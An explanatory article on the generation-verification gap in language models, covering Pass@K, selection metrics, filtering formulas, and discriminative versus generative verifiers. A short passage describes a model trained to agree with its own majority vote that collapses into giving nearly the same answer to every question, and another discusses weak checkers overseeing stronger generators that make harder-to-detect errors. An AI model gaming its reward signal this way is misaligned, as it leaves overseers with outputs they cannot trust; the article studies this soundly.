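# Generative and discriminative verifiers, and how the choice of verifier changes the measured generation-verification gap

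## What is a generation-verification gap, and how is it measured?

A generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a language model produces correct answers and how well some checking procedure recognises them. The idea draws on the fact that, for many problems such as sudoku, checking a solution takes far less work than finding one. Researchers have measured the gap in at least two ways. One measure rises when the checker improves and the other falls, so whether a large gap is good depends on which measure a paper uses.

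All of these measurements start with sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, so giving it the same problem sixteen times can produce sixteen different solutions, some right and some wrong. The model that writes these candidate solutions is the generator. A verifier is a model or program that scores a candidate without access to the correct answer. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) describes generation as determining the set of candidates and verification as choosing among them.

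### Sampling many answers and choosing one

Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled solution is correct. Pass@K, which many papers call coverage, is the chance that at least one of K samples is correct. Pass@K equals the accuracy of a perfect selector choosing from those K samples, so no real selector can exceed it.

Drawing K samples once and looking for a correct one gives a noisy estimate. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use a steadier method that was already standard for code. They draw a larger number N of samples per problem, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible K-sized subsets contains at least one of them:

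Pass@K = average over problems of [1 − (N − c choose K) / (N choose K)]

On 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH, the Pass@K of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000.

Pass@K cannot be calculated from Pass@1 alone, because problems differ in difficulty. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed Brown and colleagues' released samples and found that the same model solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. Coverage calculated from the per-problem solve rates is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

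A system that must return one answer needs a rule for selecting it from the samples. Best-of-N samples N solutions and keeps the one with the highest verifier score. With a filter, the verifier accepts or rejects each candidate separately, and the system returns one that passed. Self-consistency returns the most common final answer among the samples, without using a verifier.

*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the accuracy of majority voting converges, as the number of samples grows, to a limit that depends only on the generator's distribution of answers. If the most common answer to a problem is wrong, more samples only make voting more likely to select it. Weighting each vote by a reward model's score raises the limit, as long as the reward model gives correct solutions higher scores on average, but doesn't remove it. Brown and colleagues observed a plateau on MATH. Between 100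 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose by more than 15 points, but the largest improvement from any of their voting and reward-model methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

### Why anyone measures it

The MATH result is one reason, because for more than half of the problems the pool held a correct solution that the system did not return. A better verifier could in principle recover those answers without any change to the generator.

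The gap also matters for self-improvement, in which a model generates many answers, checks them itself, and then trains on the ones that pass. This can only help if checking adds accuracy. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that one round of training improves accuracy by at least as much as checking adds, minus whatever the trained model loses in imitating the checked answers.

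Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tried a version of this with the majority vote as the verifier. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for agreeing with its own most common answer. On two of three training sets, peak accuracy on held-out problems essentially matched that from training on true labels. On the third, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed while agreement kept rising, and the model ended up giving nearly the same final answer to every question. A gap measured before training may therefore not hold during training.

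The third use is oversight. If checking is easier than generating, a weaker but trusted checker might supervise a stronger generator. This is the most ambitious use and the least secure. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets out what such a checker would need: its acceptances must track the truth, it must use few resources relative to generation, and it must stay reliable when a generator is trained against it. The paper uses "verification gap" differently, to mean the lack of such checkers outside formal domains such as proof checking and program execution. There is also evidence that checking gets harder in the cases where oversight would need it to be easy. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that stronger generators make errors that verifiers find harder to detect, and Song and colleagues found that using a smaller model to check a larger one does not reliably produce any gain.

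### Two definitions, and a sum that links them

Song and colleagues define the gap as an improvement. Let f be the generator, g the verifier, and J(f) the average quality of f's responses, which is just accuracy when a correct response counts 1 and a wrong one 0. The verifier's scores become weights. Multiplying the probability of each response by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, gives a new distribution that leans towards responses the verifier liked. Then

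gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f)

If the weight is 1 above some score threshold and 0 below it, reweighting is filtering, and the gap is the accuracy of the responses that are kept minus the accuracy of all responses.

A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point on this measure, however good its verifier. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap. For each prompt, they divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible, which is the best possible score minus the generator's score, and then average these ratios over prompts.

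Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, define the gap as a loss. Their success rate is the share of problems on which the response with the highest score is correct, and

generation-verification gap = Pass@K − success rate

This is what selection leaves behind. The aim of their system Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers, is to make it smaller.

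Since one name for both quantities invites confusion, call the first the selection gain and the second the selection shortfall. Neither label comes from the papers. A better verifier raises the gain and lowers the shortfall. When the system returns one answer per problem, and both quantities refer to the same problems and the same number of samples, they add up:

(success rate − Pass@1) + (Pass@K − success rate) = Pass@K − Pass@1

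The verifier's success rate cancels when the gain and the shortfall are added, leaving Pass@K minus Pass@1. This total depends on the generator, the problems and K, but not on the verifier. Suppose Pass@1 is 40% and Pass@16 is 80%, so the total is 40 points. A verifier that reaches 65% has a gain of 25 points and a shortfall of 15, while one that reaches 72% has a gain of 32 and a shortfall of 8. Anyone who knows Pass@1 and Pass@K can therefore convert between the two published meanings of the gap.

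*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports all the figures needed for two benchmarks of software work, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier for both. The last three columns are calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| Benchmark and candidates | Pass@1 | After selection | Pass@K | Gain | Shortfall | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2, five attempts by GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 86.5 | 92.1 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.0 |
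| SWE-bench Verified, one attempt by each of three models | 76.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 8.3 |

The verifier achieves 38% of the possible improvement up to Pass@K on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench Verified. Song and colleagues' relative gap instead divides the improvement by the distance to a perfect score. On the Terminal-Bench averages, that would be 3.4 out of 16.9, or about 20%.

The sum also explains why, on MATH, the shortfall for the method that went from 40.50% to 41.41% grew from 42 points at 100 samples to 57 points at 10,000. Pass@K had risen, and nearly all of that rise added to the shortfall, even though the verifier had not got worse. A shortfall is therefore hard to interpret without its K.

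The identity can fail for two reasons. First, Song and colleagues average over all responses that pass the filter, which matches the accuracy of a single returned answer only if the system picks one of those responses at random. Second, a strict filter may reject every candidate. Iyengar counts that case as a failure, whereas Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, return the last attempt, which may be right.

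Another usage compares a model's accuracy at generating answers with its accuracy at verifying them, without using the verifier to select answers. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) ask a model for the capital of France, ask it separately whether Paris is the capital, and compare its accuracy on the two kinds of question. Such comparisons need a correction for guessing, which they make. Without it, a verifier that rejects every answer from a generator that is right 30% of the time would be right 70% of the time, an apparent gap of 40 points, even though it could never select an answer. Davidson and colleagues also warn that the literature applies the same term to several distinct phenomena, including recalling facts, solving computational problems and judging style.

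### What filtering does on a single prompt

The selection gain of a filter follows from three numbers. Let p be the generator's accuracy on a prompt. Let t be the verifier's true-positive rate, the chance that it accepts a correct solution, and u its false-positive rate, the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Out of many samples, a fraction p is correct and the verifier accepts t of those, which gives pt. A fraction 1 − p is wrong and it accepts u of those, which gives (1 − p)u. Accuracy among the accepted solutions is therefore

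pt / (pt + (1 − p)u)

Lu and colleagues define "verifier gain" as the verifier's precision minus the solver's accuracy, p. They tested this formula on 144 generator-verifier pairs, resampling until the verifier accepted a response or they reached ten attempts. The predicted gains correlated with the observed ones. The correlation was stronger at ten attempts than at three, as expected because the formula assumes unlimited resampling.

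| p | t | u | Accuracy after filtering | Gain (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 65.9% | 35.9 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 88.5% | 58.5 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 94.7% | 14.7 | 0.74 |

Only the false-positive rate differs between the first two rows, and the gain goes from about 36 points to about 59. The first and third rows have verifiers with identical error rates and differ only in the generator, yet the gain drops from 36 points to 15 while the relative gain rises from 0.51 to 0.74. The drop could be mistaken for a sign of a much less useful verifier, and the rise for a sign of a better one.

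The gain equals p(1 − p)(t − u) / (pt + (1 − p)u). It is positive exactly when t exceeds u, and the factor 1 − p makes it small when the generator is already good. Dividing by 1 − p removes this ceiling problem, but the resulting relative gain, p(t − u) / (u + p(t − u)), still depends on the generator. It rises with p for any fixed verifier that is better than chance.

*Odds Law* (2026) derives the same formula from Bayes' rule and puts it in a form that is easier to remember, in which acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness by t/u. At p = 0.3, the odds are 3 to 7. Multiplying by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 makes them 13.5 to 7, which is 65.9% again. Because only the ratio matters, a verifier that accepts 45% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones is as good a filter as one that accepts 90% and 20%, provided the system can draw more samples.

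Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that resampling can make up for a verifier's false negatives, because a later correct answer may pass, but not for its false positives, because more samples do not lower the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. False positives therefore cap accuracy after filtering, however many samples are drawn. If a strong model's accuracy on a single attempt is above a weak model's cap, the weak model cannot catch up by resampling.

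With few samples, accuracy falls short of the cap. For a system that returns a random accepted candidate, Iyengar gives the exact accuracy with N samples as the capped accuracy multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = pt + (1 − p)u is the chance that the verifier accepts a given sample. In the first row of the table, both published gaps grow between four and sixteen samples, even though the verifier and prompt stay the same. Four samples give 57.9% accuracy, a gain of 27.9 points and a shortfall of 18.1 from the Pass@4 of 76.0%. Sixteen samples give 65.8%, a gain of 35.8 points and a shortfall of 33.8 from Pass@16.

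The formula holds for one prompt at a time, and applying it to averages can be very misleading. Suppose two prompts have p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, and the verifier has t = 0.9 and u = 0.2. Filtering raises accuracy to 97.6% and 33.3%, so the average rises by 15.5 points to 65.5%. Putting the average accuracy of 0.5 into the formula instead gives 81.8%, a gain of about 32 points. This gain is too high because the calculation pools all accepted solutions, and most of those belong to the easy prompt. The relative gap also depends on how it is averaged, and is 0.51 as the mean over the two prompts, which is how Song and colleagues define it, but 0.31 as the ratio of the averages.

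The values of t and u also vary. *Variation in Verification* reports that the true-positive rate rises steadily as problems get easier, while the rate of correct rejections follows no predictable pattern. Adding more verifiers helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Iyengar found that for a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, at least six of eight language-model judges accepted the answer.

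Best-of-N follows a different formula, because a correct candidate wins only if it outscores all the others. Iyengar shows that as N grows, accuracy approaches the share of correct solutions among those with the highest scores, so the verifier's average error rate matters less than its errors among those solutions. If a few polished but wrong solutions get the highest scores, best-of-N becomes more likely to select one as it draws more samples. It can beat a filter built on the same scores if the highest-scoring solutions are correct. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* considers an idealised case where quality is continuous and has a correlation of 0.5 with the verifier's score. Best-of-N then captures about half of a perfect verifier's gain, even at 4,096 samples. This result assumes that the correlation holds in the extreme tail, which is hard to confirm for a real verifier.

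### What a reported gap depends on

Even with the same problems and verifier, other choices can change the measured gap a lot. Kwok and colleagues note that pooling attempts from the whole Terminal-Bench V2 leaderboard raises coverage to 98.9%, against 92.1% for their five attempts by one model, so there are more problems where a verifier could find a correct attempt or miss one. The acceptance threshold can matter as much. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system for olympiad proofs that stops searching once a panel of verifier judgments is unanimous. In a test, loosening the rule to 14 votes out of 16 raised the false-positive rate from about 1% to 17%, with the same models reading the same proofs. By the odds rule, this rise would remove most of the filter's value unless the true-positive rate had already been very low.

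A reported gap therefore depends on the task, the generator, the number of samples, the verifier, its training, the compute allowed for each check, and the rule that turns the verifier's scores into a choice.

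## How do discriminative and generative verifiers score a solution?

Most verifiers begin as ordinary language models, of the same kind as the generator whose work they check. A language model converts the text it receives into a long list of numbers at each token position. A small final layer, the language-modelling head, converts the numbers at the last position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns these logits z into probabilities for the next token:

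p(token i) = exp(z_i) / sum over all tokens j of exp(z_j)

A discriminative verifier replaces or bypasses this last step and outputs a single score. A generative verifier keeps this step, and its score comes from the words the model writes or from the probabilities it assigns to them.

### A scoring head and its two losses

*Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the language-modelling head of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a two-layer network that has a single output. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) keeps the vocabulary unchanged and uses the logit of one special token as the output. In both designs, the problem and the candidate solution go through the network in a single forward pass, and the output is the score. Because the whole text already exists, the network can process its tokens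 in parallel, whereas it must write text one token at a time.

Zhang and colleagues squeeze the logit z into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and treat the result r as the probability that the solution is correct. They train it with binary cross-entropy. For a problem x, with correct solutions y⁺ and incorrect ones y⁻, the loss is

L = −average of log r(x, y⁺) − average of log(1 − r(x, y⁻))

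A wrong solution with a score of 0.5 adds 0.69 to this loss, and one with a score of 0.999 adds 6.9, so training penalizes confident mistakes most.

The other common loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, write its central assumption as a formula: the probability that the first of two responses is the better one equals the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. The loss is therefore

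L = −average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Reward models for human preferences usually learn from pairs of responses in which a person or a stronger model has picked the better one. Montgomery and colleagues apply this method to correctness. For each training problem, they compare every correct solution with every incorrect one. They discard problems on which all ten sampled solutions were correct or all were incorrect, because those contain no such pairs.

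Bradley-Terry and binary cross-entropy losses produce scores with different meanings. Under Bradley-Terry, scores of 3 and 1 give the same loss as scores of 103 and 101, and the offset can differ from problem to problem. Montgomery and colleagues add a penalty on the squared scores that keeps them near zero, but this does not tie a given score to a specific probability of being correct. These scores work well for best-of-N, which needs only the order of the candidates, but a filter needs a threshold that means the same thing on every problem. Binary cross-entropy directly trains scores to support such a threshold, whereas someone with a Bradley-Terry verifier has to find a workable one by other means.

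### The verdict as a single word

The simplest generative verifier in Zhang and colleagues' paper answers a question. After the problem and the solution comes an instruction I, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and fine-tuning teaches the model to continue with "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones. The loss is the ordinary one for predicting the next token. The score is

r_Direct(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, I)

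The model does not have to generate the word, since the probability is available as soon as it has processed the question. The probability also carries more information than the word, so best-of-N can choose between two solutions that would both get a "Yes" but have scores of, say, 0.97 and 0.62.

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores a solution by dividing p(Yes) by p(Yes) + p(No). This can change which solution ranks higher when the model gives much of its probability to other tokens. Suppose one solution gets 0.45 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "No", with the remaining 0.50 on other tokens, while a second gets 0.60 and 0.40. The second scores higher on p(Yes) alone, but after division the first scores higher, at 0.90 to 0.60.

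A little algebra shows how close this is to a scoring head. Writing both probabilities as softmax terms and cancelling the shared denominator gives

p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)) = σ(z_Yes − z_No)

Like the discriminative score, the right-hand side is a sigmoid of one number that the network calculates in one forward pass. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses the same calculation with the tokens "+" and "−", so it doesn't need a separate classification head.

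What remains different is mostly where training starts and what it can include. A new scoring head starts from random values, whereas a language model has already learned a good deal about "Yes" and "No" from ordinary text. The generative version can also go on learning to write solutions. Zhang and colleagues make use of this by adding a second term to the loss:

L_GenRM = L(verification examples) + λ · L(correct solutions)

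Both terms are next-token losses, and λ is the weight on the second, which they set to 1/3 or 1/4 depending on the task. They found the direct verifier only comparable to the discriminative one or slightly better, which is unsurprising given how similar the two designs are.

### Writing a rationale first

The larger change comes when the verifier writes out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers call such intermediate text a chain of thought, and Zhang and colleagues call the rationale v. The prompt now contains the instruction "Let's verify step by step", or I_CoT. The verifier samples a rationale one token at a time, the question about correctness follows, and the score is again the probability of "Yes":

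r_CoT(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, I_CoT, v, I), where v is sampled from p(· | x, y, I_CoT)

Since the rationale is a random sample, so is the score. A second rationale for the same solution may find an error that the first one missed. Zhang and colleagues therefore sample K rationales, 32 by default, and average:

r_MajV@K(x, y) = (1/K) · sum over i = 1 to K of p(Yes | x, y, I_CoT, v_i, I)

They call this majority voting, although the formula averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts. The two methods can give different results. If three rationales give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the average is 0.57, which is above one half, but only one of the three favours "Yes".

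In this literature, "generative" only means that the verifier outputs its verdict as text. A statistician would call the verifier discriminative, because in all three of Zhang and colleagues' formulas the model is given the solution y and predicts only the verdict. A generative classifier in the statistical sense models how each class produces its data. Here it would estimate how probable the solution's text is among correct solutions and among incorrect ones, and combine the two with Bayes' rule. The λ term does teach the model to write correct solutions, but the score doesn't use the probability of the solution itself.

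### The streaming-subscription problem

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect of a rationale with a problem from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix at $10 a month and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at 20% off. The task is to find how much he saves. The candidate solution calculates the bundle price as 80% of $10, or $8, which gives a total of $18 and savings of $42. This ignores the word "each". The bundle costs 80% of $20, or $16, so the total is $26 and Tim saves $34.

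The discriminative verifier gave this wrong solution a score of 0.999, while the reasoning verifier's average score was 0.0015. In the rationale printed in the paper, the reasoning verifier checks the solution line by line and accepts the first two lines. At the third, it recalculates the bundle price as $10 + $10 = $20, or $16 after the discount. With those figures written down, each remaining step takes only a short calculation and a comparison. The verifier gets $26 where the solution has $18, then $34 where the solution has $42. When the system reads off the probability of "Yes", the verifier's input therefore includes a worked answer that contradicts the solution. The discriminative verifier has to do any such calculation in a single forward pass, without writing down intermediate results.

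One chosen example can show this mechanism but not how often it makes a difference. The paper's selection is one-sided, since in all fifteen worked examples in its appendix the reasoning verifier is right and the discriminative score falls on the wrong side of 0.5. Twelve are wrong solutions with high scores, and three are correct solutions with scores below 0.25.

The same examples show that a verifier can reach the right verdict through a faulty rationale. In one problem, Carol spends four hours writing a song, two hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it. The candidate solution divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and concludes that editing took 12% of her time. In its rationale, the verifier first marks the correct sum 4 + 2 + 1.5 = 7.5 as an error, then gives the same sum as the correction. It identifies the real error only in the next line. The score depends on the final verdict token,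 so such a mistake has no effect unless it changes the verdict. A readable rationale is therefore weaker evidence of sound checking than it appears to be.

### More computation on the same solution

A discriminative verifier gives the same score every time it runs on the same solution. So does the direct generative verifier, because it reads off a probability and samples nothing. Using a larger model or averaging several separately trained ones would add computation, but that amounts to a different verifier. A verifier that writes a rationale can use more computation without any change to its weights. It can write a longer rationale, in which every new token takes another pass through the network with all the earlier text as input, or it can write more rationales and average their scores.

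Another of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows how averaging makes a score more stable. A wrong solution to a MATH problem about the equation of a line had an average score of 0.438 over 32 rationales. If every rationale ended in a confident verdict, about 14 of the 32 accepted the solution, and a verifier that relied on one rationale would accept it about 44% of the time. The average over 32 would still vary from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, but far less than a single verdict, which would be close to either 0 or 1.

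Lee and colleagues write the limit of the average score as an expected value over all the rationales the verifier might produce. More samples bring the average closer to that value. If most rationales overlook the same error, further sampling makes the high score more stable but no more accurate, much as extra votes do when a generator's most common answer is wrong.

The number of rationales also determines how much compute a generative verifier uses. With N candidates and M rationales for each, Montgomery and colleagues count N(1 + M) long generations per problem, whereas using a discriminative verifier takes N generations and N forward passes.

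### Judging whole solutions and judging steps

Either kind of verifier can judge a solution as a whole or step by step. An outcome reward model learns from one label per solution, which records whether the final answer is correct, while a process reward model learns from a label for each step. The outcome model still takes the whole solution as input, as Lee and colleagues stress, but its label depends only on the final answer. A solution with faulty logic and a correct answer therefore counts as a positive example. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives this as a reason to prefer step labels, although they cost more to collect.

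*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that people use the term "outcome reward model" loosely. Some mean any verifier that predicts whether a solution is correct, while others mean a particular design that predicts the outcome at every token and then combines the predictions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) uses only the prediction at the last token as the score.

The process model in *Let's Verify Step by Step* predicts, after the last token of each step, the probability that the step is correct. One forward pass produces all of these predictions, because the network calculates an output at every position. The solution's score is the product of the step probabilities, which represents the probability that every step is correct. Lee and colleagues use the lowest step probability instead, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* mentions the average as another option.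 Three invented solutions show how much this choice can matter.

| Step probabilities | Product | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Nine steps at 0.92, one at 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Four steps at 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The product ranks the short solution above the first one, even though each of its steps scores lower, because every additional step multiplies the score by a number below one. The average ranks a solution with an almost certain error above one with no obvious error. The differences may be smaller on real solutions. Lee and colleagues tried the minimum, the average, the product and the last step's score, and found only marginal differences, with the minimum slightly ahead.

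A generative process verifier combines its step judgements in text. In the version Lee and colleagues test, the verifier writes a short assessment of each step, ends it with "correct" or "incorrect", and stops at the first incorrect step. It then answers a final question about whether the solution is correct. In the training data, the answer is "Yes" only if every step passed. The score is the normalised probability of "Yes", averaged over several rationales.

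Stopping at the first error assumes that everything after a wrong step is wrong too. Lee and colleagues describe this as the common belief behind labeling training steps only up to the first mistake, as *Let's Verify Step by Step* does. But in ProcessBench, a mathematics benchmark with human labels for each step, they found that 15.3% of cases contained a wrong step and still reached the right answer. A flawless process verifier would reject all of these. If solutions are scored by final answer, as they usually are for Pass@K, each rejection looks like a verifier error and can add to the selection shortfall.

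Papers also disagree about whether some process models are generative or discriminative. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the probabilities of a special "no error" token across steps, without any written rationale. It calls such models generative and cites the model in *Let's Verify Step by Step* as its example, because that model learns by predicting a token. Zhang and colleagues list the same model as discriminative. The algebra for "Yes" and "No" explains how both labels can be defensible. When comparing results across papers, it is more informative to ask whether a verifier writes anything before it decides.

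### Prompted judges, grades and comparisons

A verifier needs no special training to give its verdict in words. Zhang and colleagues' prompted judge is an unmodified model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. Its prompt assigns it the role of a mathematics teacher, requires a step-by-step check of the solution, and specifies the exact form of the last line so that a program can find the "Yes" or "No". The judge writes 32 assessments, and the majority verdict counts. Counting verdicts gives a coarser score than using probabilities. Only 33 scores are possible with 32 verdicts, and only two with one verdict, so candidates often tie.

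Numeric grades have a similar problem. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, gives "3 out of 5" as a typical pointwise verdict, meaning a verdict on a single response. If a judge grades sixteen candidates on a five-point scale, at least four of them must share a grade. If that is the top grade, another rule has to break the tie. How an evaluation treats ties can also affect how good the verifier appears. In *RMGAP*, a benchmark of how well reward models adapt to different preferences, Zhou and Li (2026) count a pair as correct only if the preferred response has the strictly higher score. A 7-billion-parameter model they used as a pointwise judge scored below the 50% expected from coin tosses, and ties may be part of the reason.

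*PRISM* (2026) gets finer scores from a prompted judge by having it mark each step +1, 0 or −1 and then give a separate verdict on the final answer. A program turns the step marks into a ratio and fits that ratio into a range that depends on the verdict. The score is below 0.3 if the judge called the answer incorrect and at least 0.5 if the judge called it correct. Step marks can therefore reorder solutions with the same verdict but cannot lift a rejected answer above an accepted one. The verifier call counts as failed if the program cannot read a mark for every step, which cannot happen with a scoring head.

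Judges can also compare candidates. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one, while in a listwise comparison it sees all the candidates together. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses the pairwise format, with a written critique followed by a choice of A or B. Seeing solutions side by side may expose a disagreement that is hard to notice when reading either one alone, but it changes the selection rule. Picking one of sixteen candidates by pairwise comparison takes 15 judgments in a knockout tournament and 120 if every candidate is compared with every other. A forced choice between two wrong solutions still produces a winner, so a system that relies only on comparison can't tell when all the candidates are wrong.

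### Critique first, then a scoring head

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul et al., 2024) combines the two designs by giving one model both heads. The language-modelling head first writes a critique c of the response. The scoring head then produces a number r(x, y, c) from the prompt, the response and the critique together. This score can be any real number, and the model does not give a final "Yes" or "No".

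Training takes three steps. The model first learns to imitate critiques by a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. It then writes its own critiques of all the training responses, and these replace the originals. Finally, both heads train together on

L = L_BT + λ · L_critique

where L_BT is the Bradley-Terry loss with the critiques as additional input and L_critique is the next-token loss on the critique text. Without the second term, the model could lose its ability to write critiques while learning to score.

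Training the scoring head on the model's own critiques, rather than the larger model's, improved accuracy. At test time the head receives only the model's own critiques, so a head trained on the larger model's critiques would face unfamiliar input. Ankner and colleagues trained such a version for comparison. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts with a better and a worse response to each, its average accuracy was 5.60 points lower with an 8-billion-parameter model and 3.03 points lower with a 70-billion-parameter one. *MM-RLHF* (2025), which builds a similar hybrid for images and text, instead trains its scoring head on reference critiques derived from human annotations, and uses the model's own critiques at test time.

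Because the critique is a random sample, the hybrid can also spend more computation on one response by averaging the scores from several critiques. This helped very little in Ankner and colleagues' experiments. Averaging up to sixteen critiques raised accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench by at most 0.70 points for the smaller model and 0.49 for the larger, and did not help on the other parts. Even on the reasoning problems, the smaller model improved consistently only when responses were one or two sentences long. On longer responses, accuracy fell once the number of critiques passed eight.

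## How much does the gap move when the same model checks in a different way?

Two verifiers are usually two models with different weights and training, so a difference between their gaps could have many causes. Song and colleagues removed most of these differences by having each model judge its own answers in four ways. One small model's selection gain was 5.27 points with one method and 1.26 with another. An even smaller model's gain was positive or clearly negative, depending on the method and the threshold for accepting an answer.

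### Four ways for a model to judge its own answers

The experiment uses base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Each model writes 128 answers per prompt and verifies each answer once. The experiment compares four verification methods. In the first, the model writes no reasoning, and the score is the probability it gives to the word "Correct". In the second, it reasons in text and then grades the answer from 1 to 10. In the third, it reasons and then gives a binary verdict. The fourth is a tournament, in which the model compares answers in pairs and the winners advance.

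These methods differ in what the model reads and writes, and also in how strongly they filter. A probability or a grade needs a threshold, while a binary verdict has one built in. The number of rounds in a tournament also affects how strongly it filters, as a threshold does. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct, and the model picks the correct answer 70% of the time when a pair contains exactly one. With random pairing, one round raises the share of correct answers to 38%, a second to 48% and a third to 58%, although the model's ability to compare answers stays the same.

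The results for two models of the Qwen-2 family show how much the method can matter. The gains are in percentage points.

| Model | Probability of "Correct" | Reasoning, then binary verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 5.27 | 1.26 | 4.01 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 2.38 | 2.51 | −0.13 |

The gap falls by more than half from the small model to the large one when measured with token probabilities, but doubles when measured with binary reasoning. The ranking of the two methods also reverses, but reasoning's 0.13-point lead is too small to show that it is better for the 72-billion-parameter model. It is clearer that the four-point difference between the methods at the small size has disappeared at the large one.

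One plausible explanation is that a rationale helps only if the model can write a sound one. If a small base model makes an arithmetic mistake while checking, it then bases its verdict on text that contains the mistake. Using the probability of "Correct" as the score avoids this risk because the model writes nothing before its verdict. The comparison of gains does not test this explanation directly.

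Verifying each answer only once matters for the written check alone, because the token-probability score is the same on every run. The small model's 1.26 points come from one sampled rationale per answer, and averaging several might raise that figure.

### A stricter threshold can turn a gain into a loss

Raising a threshold makes the verifier reject more answers, both correct and incorrect. Whether this helps depends on which group's acceptance rate falls faster. Suppose a generator is right 30% of the time and its own scores produce these acceptance rates at three thresholds.

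| Threshold | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy after filtering | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 60% | 39.1% | 9.1 |
| Medium | 30% | 10% | 56.3% | 26.3 |
| Strict | 5% | 8% | 21.1% | −8.9 |

The invented scores are informative over most of their range but misleading at the top, where wrong answers are overrepresented. Researchers who reported only the strict setting would conclude that the model cannot check its own work, even though the medium setting gives a large gain.

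The choice of verification method may help explain an inconsistency in Song and colleagues' paper. They write that the smallest models have no positive gap under nearly all methods, which would suggest that a model must reach some minimum size before it can improve by checking itself. But their table on combining verification methods lists a gap of 3.39 points for Qwen-2 0.5B, one of the smallest models they tested.

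The paper's full results show that the general statement is too strong. Qwen-2 0.5B has a positive gap in seven of eight settings, where a setting is a method together with its threshold, if it has one. The exception is −6.59 points, for the probability of "Correct" with a threshold of 0.8. Llama-2 7B, another of the weaker models, has no negative gaps. Only Qwen-1.5 0.5B fits the description in the text. The evidence for a minimum size therefore comes from one model, and Qwen-2 0.5B, which has the same number of parameters, is a counterexample.

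The two figures for Qwen-2 0.5B, 3.39 and −6.59, are almost ten points apart, which is more than the difference between the two methods for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. A strict threshold can produce a negative figure in two ways. The model may give its highest scores to wrong answers, as in the invented example, or the filter may leave some prompts with no answers, which lowers the average if those prompts count as failures. Only the first would mean that the model's confidence is misleading.

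### Larger models have a larger relative gap, but only with some methods

In their best-known finding, Song and colleagues report that the relative gap, which is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible, rises with pre-training compute, the total calculation used to train the base model. If this held generally, self-improvement would become more promising with each new generation of larger models.

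The relative gap grows with compute under some verification methods but not others. The trend is clearest when the model reasons before grading the answer. With that method and a threshold of 8 out of 10, the relative gap rises steadily across the Qwen-2 models but dips at the 7-billion-parameter model in the Qwen-1.5 family. The absolute gap shows no such trend with compute.

The relative gap can rise with scale while the absolute gap stays flat, because the generator also improves. Suppose checking adds 2.5 percentage points for a model that is right 60% of the time and also for one that is right 90% of the time. Checking closes about 6% of the first model's distance to a perfect score and 25% of the second's. The relative gap is four times as large for the second model, but checking adds the same number of correct answers.

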